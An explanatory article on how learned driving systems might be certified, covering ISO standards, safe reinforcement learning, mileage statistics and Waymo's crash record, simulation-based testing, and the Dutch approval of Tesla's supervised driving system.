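# Safe reinforcement learning and other new routes to certifying learned driving systems

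## What certification asks for and why learned driving systems do not fit

A learned driving system is one in which trained neural networks at least partly decide how the vehicle moves, rather than hand-written rules alone. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts those weights over many examples or trials until the outputs are good enough. Before such a vehicle may share a road with pedestrians, it must be certified, which means somebody has to decide that it meets the safety requirements for public use. The car industry developed its certification methods for software that engineers specify function by function and then write by hand, and these methods work poorly for software that learns its behaviour from data. Safe reinforcement learning, one of several approaches engineers have proposed to this problem,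 builds safety requirements into how a system learns to drive, how it operates, or both.

### Who certifies a car

In Europe, a public authority certifies each type of car before it is sold, a procedure called type approval. The maker submits the vehicle type to a national authority, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt. A testing body designated by the authority examines sample vehicles and documents, and the resulting certificate covers every car of that type throughout the European Union. In the United States, the maker itself certifies that its cars comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, without prior government approval. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, later buys and tests cars, investigates defects and can order recalls.

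Detailed guidance on developing safe software comes largely from voluntary standards, especially those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These standards still carry legal weight because they help define the state of the art. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that product-compliance laws typically require development in line with the state of the art. A maker who departs from the standards should be ready to explain why to an authority in Europe or a court in America.

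### From hazard to test

The central standard is ISO 26262, first published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. It covers functional safety, which means protection against harm from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. The requirement to brake for a pedestrian crossing the road illustrates its logic.

Engineers begin with the hazard, which here is the car failing to brake while someone crosses in front of it. They then set its risk class. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) summarises the method: engineers rate how likely the situation is (exposure), how badly it can end (severity) and whether the people involved can still avert the harm (controllability). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A at the bottom to D at the top; below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The person who might avert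 the harm is usually the driver, but it can also be a pedestrian who jumps out of the way, an example given by the consultancy Kugler Maag. A car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to avert the harm, which tends to raise the class. Failing to brake in town traffic, where people cross all the time and a collision can kill, would plausibly be rated D.

From the hazard follows a safety goal, which inherits the ASIL: the braking function shall not fail when a pedestrian is crossing. Engineers refine the goal into functional requirements, then into technical ones, and finally into requirements on hardware and software. For hand-written code the last of these might read: request full braking as soon as the distance *d* to an obstacle in the lane is no greater than the distance the car needs to stop. With speed *v*, reaction delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the condition is

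*d* ≤ *v*·*t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the right-hand side is just under 15 metres. A programmer turns the formula into code, and a reviewer can check the code against it. A tester can place obstacles at 14 and 16 metres, knowing in advance what the software must do. Anyone who doubts the 15-metre figure can trace it back to the hazard.

Engineers draw this sequence as a V, with refinement running down the left arm and testing, level by level, up the right. Part 6 of the standard, on software, recommends methods for the stages of the V. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count 83 of these methods, from naming conventions to measures of how much of the code the tests have exercised. The strength of each recommendation depends on the ASIL. They also state the underlying premise that software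 developed with adequate rigour leaves an acceptably low risk of failure. Developers can therefore rely on the rigour of the process and need not estimate how often their code will be wrong. They gather the hazards, goals, requirements and test results into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe.

A car can also run someone over when all its parts are working. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) excludes the nominal performance of the electronics from its scope. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers what that leaves out. It deals with hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where the specification omitted something or the sensors and algorithms worked as designed but were not good enough. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, a car is passing a row of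 parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. Nothing malfunctions, but the car is going too fast to stop in time because its specification did not include hidden areas where a person might be standing. The remedy is to add such areas to the car's model of the world and require an appropriate response to them.

In December 2024 ISO published guidance specific to AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI elements and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies, and adds a life cycle for data sets and a clause on retraining, revalidation and reapproval. In the introduction ISO concedes that detailed requirements on process or product are not possible, because applications vary too widely and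 the technology moves too fast. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, for which ISO/PAS 8800 provides principles rather than a list of methods like the one in Part 6 of ISO 26262.

### Where the chain breaks

If a trained network that detects pedestrians in camera images replaces the hand-written obstacle rule, the hazard, the risk class and the safety goal stay the same, but problems begin at the software requirement.

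Salay and Czarnecki observe that a programmer can implement "detect obstacles within 10 metres" with radar or lidar and some signal processing. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is harder to implement because nobody can completely define a pedestrian. Being an upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a sufficient condition, but a person in a wheelchair does not meet it, nor does someone whose head is hidden behind an object. Being under eight feet tall is a necessary condition, but most dustbins also meet it. Formal logic does not help much, since "leg" and "torso" would then need definitions too. Instead of a specification, developers have a training set of labelled images. It covers only the cases it contains, whereas a specification covers infinitely many, and dangerous situations tend to be rare in the training set.

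The network has no readable logic either. Its behaviour lies in its weights, which no reviewer can check against a requirement. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes a less obvious problem, which concerns code coverage. Software standards have testers measure how much of the code their tests exercise, to find untested or unintended functions. A network's code has such simple control flow that a single random image can exercise most of it, so a high coverage score gives the tester almost no information.

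Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods remain usable when software lacks a specification or a readable implementation, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods in each group remain usable, even if people can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97 per cent of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods do. A pedestrian-detection network lacks both a specification and a readable implementation. They did not score that combination, but the result must be worse.

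Trained networks usually fail on some of their test images, whereas a programmer can correct every error that a test reveals. Under Salay and Czarnecki's reading of ISO 26262, each failure on the test set is a serious matter at every ASIL. The measured error rate is also only a statistical estimate, and the rate on the road may differ. A misclassification is only weakly analogous to a random hardware failure, for which a very low but non-zero rate is acceptable, though industry engineers at workshops held by Borg and colleagues wondered whether the two could be treated alike. When a worn component fails in one car, a duplicate will probably still work, but a network that misses a certain kind of figure in a certain light will miss it in every car in the fleet, and so will an identical copy.

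Suppose, finally, that the maker adds ten thousand images of wheelchair users and retrains the network. When engineers change coded software, they know which lines changed and re-check whatever depends on them. Retraining doesn't confine the change in this way. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that even a second run on the same training set may produce a different network, which makes it hard to reuse any part of the earlier assessment. Many developers now fine-tune a large pretrained network for their task. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning invalidates every earlier proof or validation because it changes the weights.

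Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, has said that machine learning breaks the V-model of development. Nolte and colleagues rightly object that much of the problem comes from the open world. In their example, a car hits a pedestrian who was hidden between parked cars, and a programmer who forgot such pedestrians would have caused the same collision without a neural network. The example also shows how to restore part of the traceability. From the hidden pedestrian they derive a requirement on the car's behaviour, and from that a requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas. An assessor can trace the data requirement back to the hazard and check that the data set meets it, but this does not establish what the network has learned from those labels. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez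 and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, regarded this link as an open challenge, since safety requirements concern objects and a network works on pixels.

### Amend the standard or start again

Salay and colleagues (2017) argue for amending ISO 26262, and identify five places where a trained component needs different treatment. They recommend widening the definition of a hazard to include harm that occurs without a malfunction, as when a driver stops watching the road because the assistance seems so competent. Developers should also use tools that find faults specific to learning, such as faults in the training data. About 40 per cent of the methods for individual software units make no sense for a neural network, so the standard should state what each method is meant to achieve instead of prescribing the method itself. For example, a rule against using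 one variable name for two things would become a requirement to make the implementation clear by any accepted means.

The remaining two places concern training sets and the share of the system that is learned. On training sets, Salay and colleagues would replace the demand for a complete specification with a partial one, plus a specification of the data and a measure of its coverage. They doubt that better data alone can bring the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, so they add fault tolerance. For example, two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets could raise an alarm when they disagree. Another option is to let the learned component choose only within an "envelope" of known safe behaviours, an idea they take from a 2002 paper by Perkins and Barto on safe reinforcement learning.

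A year later Salay and Czarnecki turned these proposals into draft clauses. The first would require developers to program any safety requirement they can specify completely, rather than train a network for it. When they can't specify a requirement completely, they can sometimes substitute a stricter one that they can. For example, a programmed detector that finds all obstacles also finds all pedestrians. That is enough for braking, but not when a car must hit one of two obstacles and the system has to identify which one is a person. Other clauses would require developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, show that each feature the model uses has a causal connection with the output, and find out why a test succeeded, since a network can pass for the wrong reason.

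The 2017 paper advises against encouraging end-to-end systems, in which one large network takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands or a path. Bojarski and colleagues had trained such a network in 2016 to steer from raw sensor data. ISO 26262 presupposes a stable breakdown into parts small enough for an assessor to understand, and an end-to-end network has no such parts. Any structure researchers find inside it emerges in training and can change arbitrarily with the next training run. Salay and colleagues add that an end-to-end system sometimes also needs an exponentially larger training set than a system with a programmed architecture. The 2018 report assumes that learning stays inside individual components.

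That assumption has a drawback. Ullrich and colleagues hold that end-to-end learning, particularly in a modular form, has shown potential for better performance and therefore better safety. If they are right, an adapted standard could exclude the systems that drive best. But their position concerns how well a system drives, while the other concerns what an assessor can find out about it, and a car may drive very well yet give the assessor little to examine.

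Borg and colleagues were harsher on ISO 26262. Their study was part of SMILE, a Swedish research project with Volvo among its partners. They reviewed 64 papers on the verification and safety of learned autonomous systems, found by following references and citations from an initial 14. Many of the earlier papers dealt with neural networks in flight controllers. None of the solutions addressed how to specify requirements or how to engineer learned and conventional parts together. The project also held six workshops with industry partners, who could not say how to apply basic terms of the standard, such as whether a network is a software unit or a component, or what complete test coverage of one would be. In July and August 2017 the researchers surveyed 49 practitioners, 20 of them working mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to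 verify safety-critical machine learning, and 29 rated robustness an extremely important challenge.

They concluded that the gap "probably needs to be bridged by new standards rather than incremental updates". Their evidence that the gap exists is stronger than their evidence that it needs new standards. They recruited respondents through the project's own network and LinkedIn groups, no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and no closed question asked whether to amend ISO 26262 or replace it. The preference for new standards is their own judgement, though a reasonable one given how little they could settle in the workshops.

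Standards bodies have so far mostly chosen to amend existing standards, and progress has been slow. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the two older standards. The third edition of ISO 26262 will tailor Part 6 to machine learning, according to UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024). Omnex (2026), a consultancy, expects the edition to be published in the second quarter of 2028, about eleven years after the first paper by Salay and colleagues. Work on measurement is newer. DIN, the German standards institute, lists June 2026 as the start date for the project *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

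A new standard can adapt an existing one or replace its basis. *Adapting* it means keeping the premise that a rigorous and traceable development process yields acceptably safe software, but changing which methods count as rigorous. *Replacing the basis* means basing the certificate on something else, such as the observed behaviour of the vehicle or a property of the design that holds whatever the network does. The design that Borg and colleagues favour points towards a new basis. It is a shield (they call it a safety cage), which is a check between the learned component and the vehicle. This one monitors the network's input and hands control to conventional code when the input looks too unlike the training data. An assessor would focus less on how the developers trained the network and more on whether the monitor catches the network's failures. ISO/PAS 8800 is a mixed case because it is an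 adaptation in form but relies heavily on each project's argument.

### Learning to drive by trial and error

Most of this debate concerned perception networks trained on labelled examples. Once a car has detected a pedestrian, it also has to decide what to do. The policy is the rule that turns the perceived situation into an action, and in a learned driving system it is usually a neural network.

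One way to train the network is imitation. Developers record human drivers and adjust the network until it reproduces what the drivers did. Nobody has to define good driving, but the network copies the drivers' bad habits along with their good ones. The recordings also contain few of the situations that careful drivers avoid. A small steering error can put the car in a position slightly different from any in the recordings, where a larger error is more likely.

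Reinforcement learning needs no human to copy. The policy acts, normally in simulation at first, and after each step receives a number, the reward. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over time. The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- a set of states, each a description of the situation (the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, for instance);
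- a set of actions, such as braking, holding speed or accelerating;
- a transition rule, P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward for each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" stands for the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on what came before. Real traffic fits this only if the state holds enough information. A child who ran behind a van two seconds ago is no longer in the camera image, so the state has to include a memory of the child. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

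*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

This sum does not rule out any action. Suppose that driving on without slowing gains 2 points, that hitting the pedestrian loses 1,000, and that the chance of a collision is one in a thousand. The expected loss is 1 point, which is less than the gain, so the best policy is to drive on. A larger penalty lowers the collision probability at which slowing becomes the better choice, but below that probability the best policy is still to drive on. A badly chosen reward causes further problems, and Salay and colleagues give two examples: a car that breaks traffic law to arrive sooner, and one whose policy exploits a weakness of its sensors so that the penalty for driving too close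 to other cars is never applied.

A policy trained this way is as hard to interpret as a pedestrian recogniser, and retraining changes it just as unpredictably. But its safety is easier to specify. Once the positions and speeds are known, whether an action is safe depends largely on physics and traffic rules, and people can write formulas for it, as in the 15-metre rule. The Dagstuhl participants thought that formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, yet Troubitsyna and colleagues record successful experiments with formal verification of decision-making and path planning. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this more tractable part of the problem and leaves recognising the pedestrian as hard as before. The term covers any reinforcement learning with safety requirements built into training, operation or both, and the guarantees range from none to a proof.

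Proposals for approving learned driving systems rest on four bases, and each would have an assessor examine something different in the case of the crossing pedestrian. Under adapted standards, the assessor examines how the developers specified the data and trained and tested the network. Under approval by observed behaviour, the assessor looks at what the car does when people cross in front of it, either in a driving exam or over millions of miles. With an argued safety case, the maker explains why the risk to pedestrians is acceptable, and the assessor looks for flaws in the argument. Where safety is built in by construction, the assessor checks that a shield verifies every command as safe before it reaches the brakes, steering or motor.

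## Approval by observed behaviour: mileage statistics and driving exams

An examiner licenses a human driver by watching the candidate drive, without being able to see how the candidate thinks. Afterwards, police and insurers count the crashes. A learned driving system could win approval in the same way, based on how it drives regardless of how it works. The assessor would not need a definition of a pedestrian or an interpretable network, and could judge an end-to-end system as easily as a hand-written one. This approach is difficult because the events that matter most, above all deaths, are very rare.

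### How many miles are enough

Suppose that cars of a certain type have fatal accidents at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and that what happens in one mile has no influence on the next. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then e^(−λ*n*). The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set the probability to 5 per cent and solve for λ:

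e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a driving system covers *n* miles with no events, the rule of three puts its event rate below 3/*n* per mile with 95 per cent confidence.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this argument to American figures. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than the average human driver. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

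That is the best case. A car five times as safe as the average driver would still have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and would then fail the test. Once deaths occur, the tester has to estimate a rate, and the uncertainty of a rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of events. To know it to within 20 per cent, the tester must observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's results, all at 95 per cent confidence, show how much easier it is to measure more frequent events:

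| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent better than the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

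They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". The software engineer Derek Jones objects that a fleet can have more than a hundred cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size would already be in public use. Its mileage could therefore confirm or overturn the decision to allow the cars on the road, but would come too late to be the basis for it.

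### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has by far the most informative record. It reported more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026. Its latest crash comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven up to the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's miles were not free of them.

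Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes its own crashes from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires from operators of automated vehicles. It calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, where it has driven little. Because crashes are more frequent in dense districts, it weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

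By this measure, Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes per million miles that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. That is about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 0.29 crashes in which an airbag went off, compared with 1.61. Both rates were 82 per cent lower than the human rates. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, where the rate of injury crashes was 48 per cent below the human rate.

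The individual crash reports suggest why. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. A moving Waymo hit someone in a crash for which it might be partly to blame only once, in January 2026, when it struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour. Waymo's other possible mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a Waymo that had strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes that crash because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo has a fair reason for the second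 exclusion, since police data also leave out human-driven cars that nothing touched, but it means the comparison misses some of the harm that a badly placed stationary car can do.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in an outside study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers sorted the crash reports by hand and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, and 81 per cent below for crashes with injuries. The overall advantage was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo did 4 per cent worse than human drivers, on a small sample. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The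 two studies count different crashes over different periods, so they need not conflict, but they show how much the size of the advantage depends on the method. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects several further objections from critics. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan points out that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and he would like to see controlled experiments. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how much the remote staff who assist the cars contribute to the record. Philip Koopman notes that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Waymo replies to Koopman's point that crashes with airbag deployments,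 which don't depend on passengers, have fallen by about as much as injuries. Empty seats are also a poor explanation for the pedestrian figures. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to the sceptics in The Argument, bases its case on a serious-injury rate of about a tenth of the human one and on published data that anyone can check. The sceptics have the weaker case for injuries on city streets, because none of their objections seems large enough to cancel a difference of this size.

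The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. The group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers and found Waymo worse on serious and fatal crashes, a finding that Miller (2026) rejects. Waymo would also like a comparison with taxi drivers but says that public data on their crashes and mileage do not yet allow one.

There is much less evidence on deaths. By the time Waymo had driven 127 million miles, Zipper reports, its cars had been in two fatal crashes, without being directly responsible for either. In one, a Waymo was among the vehicles hit in a seven-car crash in San Francisco. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then struck him. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided miles by deaths and found a death rate above that of American drivers, who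 cover about 80 million miles per death. But with only two fatal crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, and the American average of about 1.25 lies well inside it. The two rates also count miles differently. When two human drivers collide fatally, the national statistics divide one death by the miles of both cars, whereas a robotaxi company divides it by the miles of its own car only.

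Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries in its comparison because it considers the mileage still too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will need about 2 billion miles. Waymo's fleet, which drives four million miles a week, would reach that total in about eight years, or sooner if it keeps growing.

Cars with a twentieth of the serious crashes would probably not kill more people than human drivers do, but inferring deaths from injuries assumes that machines fail in roughly the same ways as people, only less often. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath it, then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Counting ordinary collisions would not have revealed this weakness in advance.

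### New software and new cities

The rule of three assumes a constant rate λ. In a reply that Jones reproduces, Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, explains that this requires the car and the way people use it to stay the same, but both change all the time. Waymo pools every software version in its comparison because splitting up the miles would leave too few for firm conclusions. However, a retrained network may behave differently in any situation, so miles driven by the old one are only indirect evidence about the new one. Koopman has proposed that companies "reset the odometer" after each major update.

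How much the mileage could then show depends on the type of event being counted. Suppose Waymo drives 10 million miles with a new version, which takes two and a half weeks. If the update had made the car as dangerous as a human driver, there would be about 38 crashes with injuries, and the company would know almost at once. Only about two crashes with serious injuries would be likely, and even if none occurred, the upper limit on their rate would be 0.3 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21. For deaths, the limit would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the rate Kalra and Paddock used. To reach 275 million miles, the company would have to leave the software unchanged for about 16 months, with no deaths in that time.

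In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Cummings suggested that a flawed update might be the cause. Waymo did not address that suggestion directly, but Trent Victor, its director of safety research, told Zipper that every major update goes through rigorous testing and review.

A new city raises the same problem. Waymo had no crash with a serious injury in its first 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. But human drivers would also have a 30 per cent chance of having none. The reductions of 86 per cent in injury crashes and 94 per cent in airbag crashes are much better evidence that the system coped with the move, because they are based on more events. The record provides no evidence about driving on snow, since none of the cities in the comparison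 gets much of it.

The formula also treats each mile as independent, but cars that run the same software can fail together, so a fleet with an excellent average over several years can still do a great deal of harm in a short time. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major junctions. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go shut down all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed.

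In 1993, Strigini and Bev Littlewood set out a more general way of reasoning. They argued that nobody judges a car by mileage alone, so assessors need to ask how much a clean record should raise the confidence they already have from other evidence. In their example, an airliner must have less than one accident in a billion hours, and the flying done before certification added almost nothing to that confidence. Strigini later concluded from his work on cars that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Consistent with this, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and later uses the crash comparison to check that decision.

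### Testing in concentrated danger

If dangerous moments are too rare on the road, a simulator can produce more of them. The tester then needs a way to calculate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic, given how often it crashes in unusually nasty traffic. Statisticians have a standard technique for this, importance sampling. Let *x* stand for everything the surrounding vehicles do in one encounter, *p*(*x*) for its probability in real traffic, *q*(*x*) for its probability in the simulator, and *c*(*x*) for 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 if it does not. The crash probability in real traffic is

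Σ *p*(*x*)·*c*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*)·[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]·*c*(*x*).

The tester can therefore draw encounters from *q* and weight each crash by *p*/*q*. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one in 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in one in a hundred of those cases. Its true crash rate is one in a million encounters. If the simulator makes drivers cut in once in every ten encounters, 100,000 simulated encounters yield about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of one thousandth, so together they count as 0.1 crashes in 100,000 encounters, which matches the true rate of one in a million. In natural traffic, the tester would need 100 million encounters to see as many crashes.

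Choosing *q* is hard because a crash usually results from a sequence of moves by several vehicles, and there are far too many sequences to list. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), by Feng, Sun, Henry Liu and colleagues, trains the simulated traffic to find the dangerous ones. Starting from recorded human driving, the surrounding vehicles learn by reinforcement learning when to make a hostile move and which one to make. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because nearly every moment of driving is harmless and offers nothing to learn from. The method therefore removes the harmless moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together, which is what "dense" means in the title. In tests with a real automated car on a motorway track and an urban track, surrounded by simulated vehicles, it reached an estimate between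 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than natural traffic would have.

The reinforcement learning here trains the traffic and leaves the tested car's policy unchanged. The method measures the car's behaviour but does not guarantee how it will behave. Its great advantage over road miles is that a developer can repeat the measurement for every new software version before release.

The test's accuracy depends on *p*, the model of how people really drive. If the recordings make a certain manoeuvre look ten times rarer than it is, every crash it causes will count for a tenth of what it should. Crashes that the simulator never generates do not count at all. If the car receives the positions and speeds of simulated vehicles directly, the test examines its decisions but not its perception, so a network that fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair can still pass.

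### Europe's driving exam

European authorities must decide on type approval before sale, so they cannot base it on a long record in public service. They normally rely on detailed rules, each with its own test. For systems that steer, brake and accelerate while a human supervises, those rules are in UN Regulation 171. *ADAS L2 developments*, a June 2026 presentation by two officials of RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gives two reasons why an end-to-end system may not meet them all (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026). Developers sometimes cannot practically hold one large network to specific limits, and traditional tests rely on repeatable behaviour, which such a network may lack.

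Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 offers a way round. A maker whose new technology is incompatible with existing rules can apply for an exemption, and the authority must grant approval if the application meets three conditions:

- it states why the technology is incompatible with the rules;
- it describes the consequences for safety and the environment, and the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level" of protection to that of the rules in question;
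- it includes test descriptions and results that prove this equivalence.

The approval at first covers only the country that issued it. The European Commission must authorise any extension to the whole Union, and the member states vote on that authorisation. The extension process also starts a discussion about changing the rules so that later systems of the same kind need no exemption.

RDW's procedure, as Gouweleeuw and Mostert outline it, begins with an audit of the maker's organisation and an assessment of the safety concept and the simulation tools. Track tests and validation on public roads follow, and then a final review of the safety concept. Once the car is on sale, the maker must monitor it and report to the authority, and both must assess what software updates mean for the exemptions. In their slides, the officials sum up part of this as a "Driving Behaviour Exam", next to the phrases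 "Proving Statistical Relevance" and "real world performance", but they set no pass mark.

A driving test for a human can take less than an hour because the examiner can assume a great deal, for example that someone who handles a roundabout well will also recognise a child on a scooter and know not to drive into floodwater. The examiner cannot assume this of a learned system. Liu told Zipper that about 95 per cent of the situations in which an automated car crashes or gives up control are routine for a human. An exam for such a system therefore has to be much longer and more varied, and it still samples only a small part of what the system will meet.

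### The approval of Tesla's supervised system

The best-known case is Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the company now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It is a driver assistance system, and RDW stresses that a car using it is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible throughout. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road and be ready to take over. Sensors check that they are paying attention. RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026, according to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. Ford had obtained an earlier Article 39 approval for hands-off driving on motorways.

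RDW had examined the system for more than 18 months. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that the review covered 1.6 million kilometres (about a million miles) of European driving and more than 400 requirements. Even if nobody died over that distance, the rule of three would only put the death rate below 300 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 250 times the American average. The case for equivalent safety in respect of deaths must therefore rest on the audits, the track tests and the safety concept. Outsiders cannot judge how well these support it, because the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested this in 2024.

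The driver also makes the evidence harder to interpret. RDW observed a system under supervision, so a good result may be due to the system, to the person who corrects it, or to both. That is acceptable for approving an assistance system, which people will also use under supervision, provided that ordinary owners supervise as carefully as the test drivers did. RDW argues that strict monitoring of the driver makes this system safer than other assistance systems. In the United States, however, Popa reports that NBC News journalists found 43 videos of Tesla drivers sleeping or not paying attention, and some owners deceive the camera with sunglasses or photographs of themselves. RDW points out that the American and European versions are not comparable. The software may differ, but people's tendency to stop paying attention is unlikely to. Supervised miles are even weaker evidence for a car without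 a driver, and Waymo argues that they cannot replace driverless ones.

Tesla also sent European regulators its own safety studies. Reuters asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine them, and all seven found no evidence for the claim that the system prevents fatal crashes. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that Tesla had compared cars driven by its own professional drivers using the system with all Teslas driven by ordinary owners in Europe. The first group had covered at most hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates. Tesla instead compared signs of risky driving, such as honking, rare use of turn signals and hard braking. The researchers considered the first two poor measures of crash risk, and the link between hard braking and crash rates not well established. Reuters also obtained correspondence in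 which Tesla pressed RDW to make its review less intensive, and Tesla had some influence on the test methods. RDW replied that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently, and that contact with them is routine.

The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group in Brussels, challenged the approval within a week. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it argued that the system's functions seemed to go beyond even the planned extension of Regulation 171. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* added that no public evidence supported RDW's statement that correct use contributes to road safety, and that US authorities had two open investigations into the version sold there, one over cars running red lights. Regulators in Finland and Norway have also raised concerns. Speeding often comes up because drivers can set the system to exceed the limit.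 Denmark's road authority holds the driver fully responsible for speed, according to Just Auto.

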